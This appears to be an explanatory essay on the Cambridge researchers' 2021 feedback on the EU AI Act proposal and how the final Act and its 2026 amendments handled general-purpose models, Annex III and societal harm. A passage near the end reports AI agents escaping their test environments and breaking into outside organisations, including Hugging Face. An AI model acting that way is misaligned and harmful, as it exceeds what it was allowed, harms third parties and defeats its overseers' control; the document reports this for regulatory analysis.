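# The Cambridge researchers' 2021 feedback on the EU AI Act proposal, and what became of it

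## The 2021 proposal and the Cambridge submission

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the first draft on 21 April 2021 (the 2021 proposal), and the EU adopted the final law in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the Act). Six researchers were among the many people who contributed to the debate in between. Most of them worked at two University of Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the effects of AI on society. Their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) (the submission) appeared on CSER's website on 10 August 2021. They backed the Commission's approach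 and wanted a law that the EU could adapt as AI changed and that counted harm to society as well as to individuals.

### How the 2021 proposal worked

In 2021, the plan for an AI law was only about two years old. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis of the draft, traces the first public sign of it to a few cryptic sentences the Commission wrote for a meeting of EU leaders in Sibiu in 2019. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, then promised legislation, and in February 2020 the Commission set out its options for public consultation in a White Paper.

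The draft that followed, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), regulated AI mainly according to what people use it for. Commentators usually describe four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft lists three levels of risk (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal) and treats transparency separately. This is more exact, because a single system could be subject to both high-risk and transparency duties. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk, and its provider would also have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine.

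The proposal prohibited four practices. The first two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting people's age or disability. The third was social scoring by public authorities. The fourth was police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children or stopping a terrorist attack. Fines for breaking these rules could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

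An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first was under existing product law. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product such as a machine, toy or medical device, or was itself such a product, and the law already required an outside body to check that product. The second was to have a use listed in Annex III. In both cases most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and security. Before selling the system, the provider also had to complete a conformity assessment, which checked that the system met these requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers would do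 this assessment themselves.

Transparency duties were much lighter. People had to be told when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake had to disclose it, with some exceptions. For all other systems, the proposal offered only voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this group, including spam filters and video games.

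Much of this depended on a system's "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use the provider has in mind, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission took the idea from product safety law, and it suits products with a single use. The provider of a language model would have almost no duties if it sold the model for writing product descriptions, but the full set if it sold the same model for ranking job applications. Providers would also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only when managing the risks of a system that already counted as high-risk. If a provider named no particular use, it was hard to say whether the rules for high-risk systems applied.

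Annex III grouped its use cases under eight area headings:

1. biometric identification and categorisation of people
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. access to essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Each heading covered only the use cases listed under it. Under employment, for instance, these were recruitment and selection, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and performance monitoring. The eighth heading included democratic processes, but its only use case was tools that help judges research and apply the law.

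The Commission could lengthen the list by delegated act, a rule that changes parts of a law, within limits the law sets, without a new legislative procedure. Under Article 7 of the Commission's draft, a new use had to fall under one of the eight headings and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Parliament or the Council could block any such act within three months (six, if either asked for an extension) and could withdraw the power altogether. The Commission had similar powers over the list of techniques that counted as AI, the contents of the technical documentation and the assessment procedures. It could not use them to change the eight headings, the prohibitions or Annex VIII, which set out what providers had to enter in a public database of high-risk systems. The draft also required the Commission to consider once a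 year whether Annex III needed changing.

### From proposal to law

The Commission accepted comments on the 2021 proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then had to agree on a text. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two institutions and the Commission then held private negotiations, known as a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023.

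The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act and says its most significant change is to postpone duties for many high-risk systems, including the uses in Annex III. Most of the submission was about those duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

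### The researchers and their earlier response

The submission was written by Sam Clarke, Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas, Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They introduce themselves as academic researchers on AI with positions at CFI, CSER and the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo works. On its website, CSER describes the text as a response that "our researchers submitted". Neither that page nor the submission describes it as the position of CSER or CFI, so it is best read as the six researchers' own view.

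All of the six except Clarke had already responded to the White Paper, together with Alexa Hagerty. Their main recommendation, in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), was that the Commission keep its planned framework and "not water it down". Several ideas in the 2021 submission first appear there, including a database of AI incidents, records of the computing power used to build a system, and attention to harms that spread across a whole society. They added that such harms can depend on scale, since a social media recommender system might pose little risk when it affects thousands of people but a serious one when it affects tens of millions.

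The 2020 response was firmer than the 2021 submission on two points. First, it insisted that independent testing centres check high-risk systems before they reach the market, because "self-assessment cannot ensure trustworthy AI", and it cited Volkswagen and Boeing among companies where self-assessment had failed. The 2021 proposal nevertheless let providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. The submission did not object to this and gave no reason for dropping the point. Second, the 2020 response explicitly said that suppliers of multi-purpose AI components should meet the same requirements as the firms that build applications from them. The 2021 submission was more tentative about general-purpose systems.

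### What the submission asked for

Clarke and colleagues were "generally very supportive" of the proposal, especially its risk-based approach. They hoped that, as the first legal framework for AI anywhere, it would help set international standards. They also credited the Commission for features that already made the draft adaptable, such as its broad definition of AI and its expandable lists.

They had two worries. One was whether the law could adapt to new capabilities and risks, given how often regulation has fallen behind technology. The other was whether it could manage AI's broader effects on society, including cases where no particular person suffers much direct harm. Their example is AI-generated content that wears away public trust in scientific information. They did not think that legislation could do all of this, and addressed some of their advice to the institutions around the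 law. In brief, they asked the EU to:

- let the Commission add uses to Annex III from outside the eight area headings, and add systems that pose a substantial risk of harm to society
- consider how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems
- consider what to do about companies that play down the role of AI in their decisions
- allow the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises the Commission, to propose changes to the annexes
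- set specific times for reconsidering which systems the law covers
- make the evaluation of harm to society part of the requirements for high-risk systems
- open up the drafting of common specifications (technical documents that the Commission adopts and that a provider can follow to show compliance), so that industry does not capture it
- add explanation and examples to the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems
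- connect the law to a wider system of oversight, with more channels for complaints, Board members who have expertise in monitoring AI, a European database of safety incidents, public funding for work on monitoring and assessment, and a power to update Annex VIII

The recommendations varied widely in how much they demanded. Some were drafted amendments, such as deleting one condition from Article 7 or inserting a new paragraph in Article 60, while in others the researchers asked the Commission only to consider a problem. Their request for set review times was partly redundant because the proposal already included a yearly review of Annex III, but they also wanted dates for other parts of the law.

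The recommendation on general-purpose systems belongs with the latter. The researchers were concerned about what happens when somebody adapts a general system to a high-risk use, such as decisions in a legal or healthcare setting, because it was unclear which company would then have to meet the requirements. They strongly urged the Commission to work this out before such systems became more dominant, but did not propose an answer. They did not ask for duties on a model merely because it was general-purpose, though readers who know that the finished Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models may take the submission for an early call to regulate every such model.

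### Evidence of influence

There is no direct evidence that the submission changed the law. No known Commission, Council or Parliament document cites it as the reason for an amendment, and CSER claims no impact for the submission on its own page about it.

The researchers did have access to the Commission before the 2021 proposal. Clarke and colleagues mention "many useful discussions" with it and a presentation at the 2020 assembly of the AI Alliance, a forum of roughly 4,000 stakeholders. The researchers had also commented on the draft ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Those comments could have had an influence, because the Commission derived the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, but they were among more than 500 submissions. All of these contacts came before the proposal, so they are not evidence that the later comments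 on it had any effect. Belfield's interview with the news outlet Science|Business, which CSER lists on its site, shows only that he took part in the public debate.

Agreement between the researchers and the Commission is also weak evidence that the researchers influenced it. The White Paper consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and most respondents favoured a risk-based approach, as the Cambridge group did. If anyone influenced the Commission on that question, it could have been any of those respondents.

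The submission also came late, because it was addressed to the Commission, which had already published its draft and could no longer rewrite it alone. From then on, Parliament and the Council decided on the text as equals. An idea from the submission could reach the final law only if a member of Parliament or a government took it up, or a Commission official argued for it in the trilogue. Other people were also putting forward many of the same ideas. The passages that the researchers drafted as legal text offer the best chance of tracing the submission's influence, since a distinctive phrase that reappeared in a later version would be less likely to be a coincidence than a shared concern.

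## General-purpose systems and who carries the duties

In the submission's recommendation on general-purpose systems, Clarke and colleagues gave the examples of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. They expected other companies to buy such systems "off the shelf" and adapt them, for instance by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on their own data) for legal or healthcare decisions. They thought loopholes could arise if it was unclear whether the original maker or the downstream provider (the company that builds its own product on the system) had to comply.

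Their example is too broad, because much legal and medical software was not high-risk. Annex III covered tools that help judges apply the law, but not tools for law firms. Medical software was high-risk if it counted as a medical device that an outside body had to check, and software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually does. A narrower example is a company that fine-tunes GPT-3 into a tool that helps judges apply the law, and sells it to courts.

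### The court tool under the 2021 proposal

The company would most likely have been the provider, since it had developed a high-risk system and sold it under its own name. The draft was clearer on this point than the submission suggests. OpenAI would have had none of the duties for high-risk systems as long as it did not market GPT-3 for courts. Article 28 set out when responsibility passed from one company to another, but it dealt with systems that were already high-risk, which GPT-3 was not.

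Two gaps remained. First, the company had to answer for a model whose training data it had never seen, and no binding rule required OpenAI to help. A recital (an explanatory passage without legal force) only asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate". Second, if a court bypassed the specialist company and used a general chatbot to help decide cases, there might be no provider at all, because the chatbot's maker never intended that use and the court would seem to be a user.

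### Article 52a and the case against it

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2021, proposed a partial redraft of the Act on 29 November, less than four months after the submission appeared. The redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems. Slovenia wrote that it had worked from Council discussions and written comments by 18 member states, and did not mention outside submissions.

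Under the Slovenian text, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one triggered no duties. Anyone who sold or used such a system for a regulated purpose became the provider, so the company with the court tool would have had all the duties and OpenAI none. A court that used a general chatbot to help decide cases would also have become a provider, which closed one of the gaps. The other gap remained because the request that suppliers cooperate was still only in a recital.

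There is a good case for this arrangement. Many of the requirements make little sense without a use in mind. OpenAI cannot say how accurate GPT-3 needs to be, or who should oversee it, without knowing whether it will summarise case law or write advertisements. The company that chooses the use has that information and can also decide not to go ahead. If OpenAI had to prepare for every high-risk use, it might do a lot of work on uses nobody ever tried.

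The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argued the opposite in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It thought the original developers, almost all of them large American or Chinese companies, were best placed to assess their systems. It said that one flaw could spread to hundreds of products, and cited research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. It also drew on a paper in which ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, warned that small firms might find compliance too costly or even technically impossible, and that they would be fully responsible for any damage, with no proper means of redress against the developer.

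The institute proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body check them before sale. Developers would have to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, but the other high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible". With that qualification, the institute conceded part of the Slovenian argument, since a developer cannot fully meet requirements that depend on a use it does not know. The institute responded by proposing that both companies could be providers at once. Its list of influential general-purpose systems includes GPT-3 and MuZero, the two systems the submission had named, but both were well known, so the overlap is poor evidence that the institute borrowed from the submission.

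### The Council's and Parliament's answers

The Council dropped Article 52a. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and this time gave duties to the original developer. Under Articles 4a and 4b, a general-purpose system that could serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, had to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first adapt those requirements to general-purpose systems, within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The developer would assess its own compliance and have to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on its product.

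Article 4c exempted developers from these duties if their instructions expressly and in good faith excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and they had to act against any misuse they learned of. In the court example, OpenAI could have either met the adapted requirements and helped the company, or forbidden high-risk uses and enforced the ban. Either way, the company would have been the provider of the court tool.

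In April 2023, researchers led by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and several other organisations published a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. They approved of the Council's definition of general-purpose AI but argued that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard disclaimer. In their view, companies that later use a system often lack the access and resources to deal with every risk. Some risks also come from the developer's choice of data and design, and they thought nobody could effectively correct these in the finished application. They also warned against narrow tests that would turn compliance into a box-ticking exercise.

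Parliament's position of June 2023 went further. Article 28 made the company that turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one its provider, and required the original provider to hand over technical documentation and give technical access or other help. Article 28b then placed duties on the developer of every "foundation model", Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Before release, the developer had to:

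- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts
- check the suitability of its data sources and look for possible biases
- test the model's performance, safety and security
- write documentation that would let downstream providers comply
- register the model in an EU database

These duties applied whatever the model was used for, and a disclaimer did not remove them. OpenAI would have had to carry them out even if no court ever used GPT-3. The company responsible for the court tool would still have had all the duties for that tool, but it would also have had a legal right to OpenAI's help.

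### Self-regulation and the underlying disagreement

France, Germany and Italy objected late in the trilogue. In a joint paper that reached the press in November 2023, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish model cards, short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could add them later if companies broke the codes. The governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, where they saw the risks, rather than the technology. They also worried that untested rules could hold back innovation in Europe.

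They were right that a language model does no harm until somebody runs it, and that the same model can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. But a bias learned in training can appear in every product built on the model, and so can abilities nobody planned. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. Some causes of harm are therefore in the model before anyone uses it, and the developer is usually the only company that can remove them at the source.

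The court example depends more on whether the downstream company can comply without help. The company can test the finished tool on realistic cases, probably better than OpenAI could, because it knows the courts. It can also check the court records it used for fine-tuning, but not the much larger body of text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and it cannot find out which weaknesses OpenAI already knows about. Even the Slovenian presidency wanted suppliers to cooperate, so the practical question was whether the law should force them to, and this was also the part of the dispute closest to the submission's question.

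### Article 25 of the Act

Article 25 of the Act resolves the question raised in the submission. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article in its current form. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. This seems to include a court that adopts a general chatbot to help decide cases. A company that builds a court tool from a bare model is the provider of a new system under the ordinary definition. In both cases, the duties for the high-risk system fall on whoever chose the high-risk use, as they did in the Slovenian text.

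The original provider of a system must now give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, specified that this help must include, where relevant, enough documentation to assess compliance, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also added "AI model" to the list of supplies that require a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system. The 2024 wording had listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but not models, so a company that bought only a model had a weaker claim to such an agreement.

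The Act kept the disclaimer, however. A provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one need not cooperate or hand over documentation under this rule. Article 25 omits the Council's conditions that the exclusion be in good faith and that the provider act against misuse. In that respect the Act is weaker than the text the AI Now Institute and its co-signatories criticised. Their objection has less force against the Act as a whole, because a disclaimer does not exempt a developer from the separate rules on models.

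Researchers mostly agree on how the duties are divided but are less confident that the division will work. According to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automating compliance, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must document what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents the system searches. It mostly has to rely on the developer's paperwork for the original model, and pass that on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found that "significant asymmetries remain" between companies along the chain, and noted that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto their customers.

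Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this possibility to a recital and to the Act's definition of a provider, and argues that unclear definitions still leave doubt about who has which duties. The Commission tried to limit the problem in guidelines of July 2025. Under these, a company normally becomes a model provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning for courts would use far less than that.

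### Chapter V and the developers of models

Chapter V goes beyond anything the submission asked for, because it regulates models whether or not anyone puts them to a high-risk use. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and comply with the Act
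- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the training data

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below this threshold as posing systemic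 risk.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The submission had suggested red-teaming, a similar practice, for high-risk systems. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

GPT-3, one of the submission's examples, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so OpenAI would have only the basic duties for it. But GPT-3 was among the most capable models in the world in 2020, so it could have met the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities then. MuZero, another of the examples, would probably not count as a general-purpose model at all, because DeepMind trained it separately for each game.

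*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that the Act already requires model developers to take some steps against downstream harm, such as sharing information, and discusses requiring more. For example, developers could have to vet customers before letting them fine-tune a model, or prevent modifications that use more than a set amount of computing power. For the court tool, such rules would make OpenAI partly responsible for who its customers are, which Article 25 does not do.

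### The Code of Practice and the first enforcement

Chapter V is worded generally, and much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. The safety and security chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign this chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against those limits and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators.

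Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A voluntary code resembles what France, Germany and Italy had wanted, except that the duties this one covers are binding. The European Parliament and Council stated in the Omnibus that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so signing does not prove that a company obeys the law.

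The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, soon used the mildest of these powers, the demand for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that it had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

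The requests followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations during the two companies' own tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

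These incidents count against the view that risk arises only when a finished product is used. No downstream company was involved, and nobody had chosen a high-risk purpose from Annex III. A defender could reply that testing is also a use, and that the fault lay in how the developers ran the tests. Even so, the developers were the only companies that could have prevented the harm, and a law that regulated only downstream uses would not have covered it.

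The Act may not cover the incidents either. Some lawyers think they fall under its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale and whether the tests count as "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the exemption.

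The rules for the court tool will take effect later, because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 25. That article will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can rely on Article 53 for information, but not on the fuller help that Article 25 provides for. The researchers wanted the question settled well before these dates.

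National authorities and the AI Office will also divide oversight. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but it excluded tools for the administration of justice and products such as medical devices. National authorities will therefore supervise the court tool even if OpenAI builds both the tool and its model, while the AI Office supervises the model.

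## Adding new high-risk uses and counting harm to society

The Act's rules on models apply to the companies that develop them. Whether a product built on a model counts as high-risk still depends mostly on the list of uses in Annex III, so it matters how easily the EU can add to that list. Clarke and colleagues thought the 2021 proposal made adding uses too hard.

### The two conditions in Article 7

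Article 7(1) of the 2021 proposal set two conditions for adding a use to Annex III. The use had to fall within one of the annex's eight areas (point (a)) and be at least as risky as the uses already listed, in both severity and probability (point (b)). Article 7(2) listed what the Commission had to consider when comparing risks, including how widely people used the system, what harm it had already done, whether people could opt out, and whether other EU laws already dealt with the problem.

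Because a use had to meet both conditions, the Commission could not add a use from outside the eight areas, however dangerous it was. The researchers' example was a personal assistant that gives people important financial, legal or medical advice. Bad advice could seriously affect someone's health or safety, but the assistant did not seem to fit any of the areas. The justice area, for instance, covered tools for judges, not an app that tells a tenant how to fight an eviction.

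The Cambridge researchers proposed deleting point (a). Point (b) would have stayed, so the Commission would still have had to show that a new use was as risky as the existing ones. ECNL (2022), a European organisation that works on civil society law, also objected that point (a) ruled out new areas, and that the draft did not explain how the Commission would gather evidence for its decisions.

### Harm without an individual victim

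The researchers also wanted the Commission to be able to list systems that posed a substantial risk of harm to society. Their example was again personal assistants, which could promote certain products, services or ideologies well above others. If millions of people used an assistant that slightly favoured one political party, each of them might lose very little and be unable to show that the assistant had violated their rights, but the combined effect could change an election. The researchers worried about such shifts in markets, democracies and the information ecosystem.

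Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, also argued in 2021 that harm to society is more than the sum of harms to individuals and groups. She used environmental law as a model because it can protect a public interest even when no individual can prove an injury.

Clarke and colleagues suggested changes in three places:

- Article 7, where the Commission would consider harm to society when it judged the extent of a system's potential harm
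- Article 9, where providers of high-risk systems would have to evaluate broader societal harms as a step in their risk management
- Annex IV, where the technical documentation would have to cover possible societal impact

The suggestion for Article 7 was probably too weak. The researchers proposed interpreting Article 7(2)(d) more broadly, but that point covered only the extent of "such harm", meaning the harm to health, safety or fundamental rights in point (b). The Commission could have used a broader reading to measure those harms more generously, but it could hardly have used one to count other kinds of harm. The researchers would have needed to propose changing point (b) to achieve that. The other two changes would have applied only to systems that were already high-risk, so they would not have affected the personal assistant unless the Commission had listed it first.

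A duty to assess harm to society could also be hard for providers to carry out. A company that sells software for screening job applications can test whether it rejects more women than men. The company would find it much harder to predict how the labour market will change if most employers use similar software, because that depends on its competitors and customers. If the duty is vague, providers might do little more than add the same standard paragraph to every file.

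The EU has instead put a duty of this kind in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. This fits the researchers' point in 2020 that such harms can depend on scale. But the duty does not cover a personal assistant that is neither a platform nor a search engine.

### Parliament's version and the final text

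Parliament's position of June 2023 was very close to what the researchers wanted. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares it with the Commission's and Council's versions. Parliament deleted point (a) and let the Commission add whole areas as well as individual uses. It also added the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the interests that counted, both in Article 7 and in the provider's risk management. The match is weak evidence that the submission influenced Parliament, because a deleted clause leaves no distinctive wording to trace and ECNL had made the same objection.

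Most of this was dropped in the trilogue. The final wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, keeps both of the original conditions and lets the Commission add or modify use cases but not areas. The list of factors the Commission must consider is longer than in 2021 and now includes how autonomously a system acts and whether the harm falls disproportionately on a particular group. The list also includes a system's benefits for "society at large", but it has no matching item for harm to society. The provisions on risk management and technical documentation do not mention societal harm either.

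The Commission could argue that a threat to democracy is an adverse impact on fundamental rights under point (b), because Article 1 of the Act, in the version that Osborne Clarke reproduces, refers to fundamental rights "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The Commission would still have to show that the risk was as great as that of the listed uses, and that the system belonged to one of the eight areas.

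Parliament and the Council acted on some harms to society themselves. They added to Annex III AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and they included harm to society as a whole in the definition of systemic risk for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also made the AI Office the supervisor of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. One stated reason is their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The change does not make any more of those systems high-risk.

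### The case for keeping the areas fixed

There are good reasons to limit the Commission's power. A company that makes a travel app can look at the eight headings and be fairly sure it will not have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the Commission could add any use, the company would be less certain about duties that are expensive and take a long time to prepare for. Even then, the Commission would have to satisfy point (b), and Parliament or the Council could block its decision.

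The constitutional objection is more serious. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate power to the Commission only over the "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that rules are essential if adopting them requires political choices that are the legislature's responsibility. On this view, only Parliament and the Council can decide whether to regulate a new part of life, such as personal advice. Adding another use under employment is different because they have already decided to regulate AI in that area.

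This argument is not conclusive, and Parliament evidently did not accept it, since Parliament proposed giving the Commission the wider power. The legislature has also delegated other important decisions about the Act. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must decide where to limit the high-risk requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard, which the Omnibus describes as amending "non-essential elements". A defender of fixed areas could reply that this power comes with a clear legal test, but point (b) is also a legal test. The Court has not had to decide whether a power to add areas would be lawful, because the final Act did not give the Commission that power.

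### Review dates and the AI Board

The submission's procedural requests were more modest. The researchers noted that arms control regimes have struggled to keep their lists of controlled goods up to date, even with the power to do so. They therefore wanted fixed dates for reviewing the annexes and other parts of the law, and for the AI Board to be able to propose changes.

Slovenia's November 2021 redraft for the Council of the European Union replaced the yearly review of Annex III with one every 24 months. But it required the Commission to report its findings to Parliament and the Council, and it added a similar review of Annex I, which then listed the techniques that counted as AI.

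The Act went back to a yearly review and kept the duty to report. Under Article 112, the European Commission reviews both Annex III and the list of prohibited practices each year. But it only has to report on whether to extend Annex III's area headings or add new ones by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that. It can only propose such a change, which Parliament and the Council would have to pass as a law. The original Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, and at that pace a new area might not exist until late 2031.

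The researchers got most of what they wanted for the Board. *Article 66*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Board recommend changes to Annex III and to the prohibitions on its own initiative. The Commission must take the Board's views into account in its reviews, but it does not have to follow them.

### The first review

The first yearly review was due in August 2025, but the European Commission finished it about nine months late, on 20 May 2026 (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). By then much of the evidence was old, because the public consultation had closed in July 2025 and the incident data stopped at the end of May 2025.

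The consultation drew 547 responses. Around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, broader versions of existing ones, or new areas. The Commission reported that a substantial number considered the list in Annex III adequate, but it counted everyone who had not commented on the question as satisfied, so the result does not show that the other 80% approved of the list.

The Commission also consulted member states through the Board's subgroups. Many saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early because the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. A more powerful Board would therefore probably not have proposed changes in this round.

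One member state and several respondents asked about mental health chatbots, which are similar to the researchers' example of an assistant that gives medical advice. The Commission replied that some are medical devices, that the most harmful ones may already be illegal as a form of manipulation, and that those that recognise emotions may be high-risk. It accepted that most others do not fit any listed use, and decided to monitor them and gather more evidence before considering an amendment.

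This supports the researchers' prediction that important uses would fall outside Annex III. It does not show that point (a) was the obstacle, because the Commission said it was waiting due to a lack of evidence and practical experience. But if the Commission does decide to act, point (a) could well be an obstacle, because the closest area is probably essential services, and it would be hard to argue that a companionship app is an essential service. The Commission left the area headings out of this review, since it does not have to report on them until 2028.

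Political disinformation is a harder case for the researchers, because deleting point (a) would have made no difference. The Commission found many incidents that belonged under the heading on justice and democratic processes but did not clearly match a use listed there. It did not propose an amendment, although point (a) did not prevent one. It pointed to the Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and to other laws on platforms and political advertising, and said it would clarify whether some of the systems involved already counted as tools for influencing elections.

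The review ended without any amendment to Annex III. The Commission wants a "demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a use, and it is reasonable to wait to see how the current list works in practice. However, the Omnibus has since postponed the rules for these uses to December 2027, so the Commission can give the same reason for waiting in its next reviews. If it does so each time, a yearly review will not make the law much more adaptable in its first years.

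### The ban on AI-made intimate images

Parliament and the Council acted faster on a different problem. In the same review, the Commission found that the Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added both to the prohibited practices in Article 5 through the Omnibus, which they adopted on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

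The ban on non-consensual material covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person engaged in sexual activity. A provider may not sell a system meant to produce such material. Although the Act usually focuses on a system's intended purpose, a provider also may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore apply to a general image generator whose provider never advertised it for this use. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

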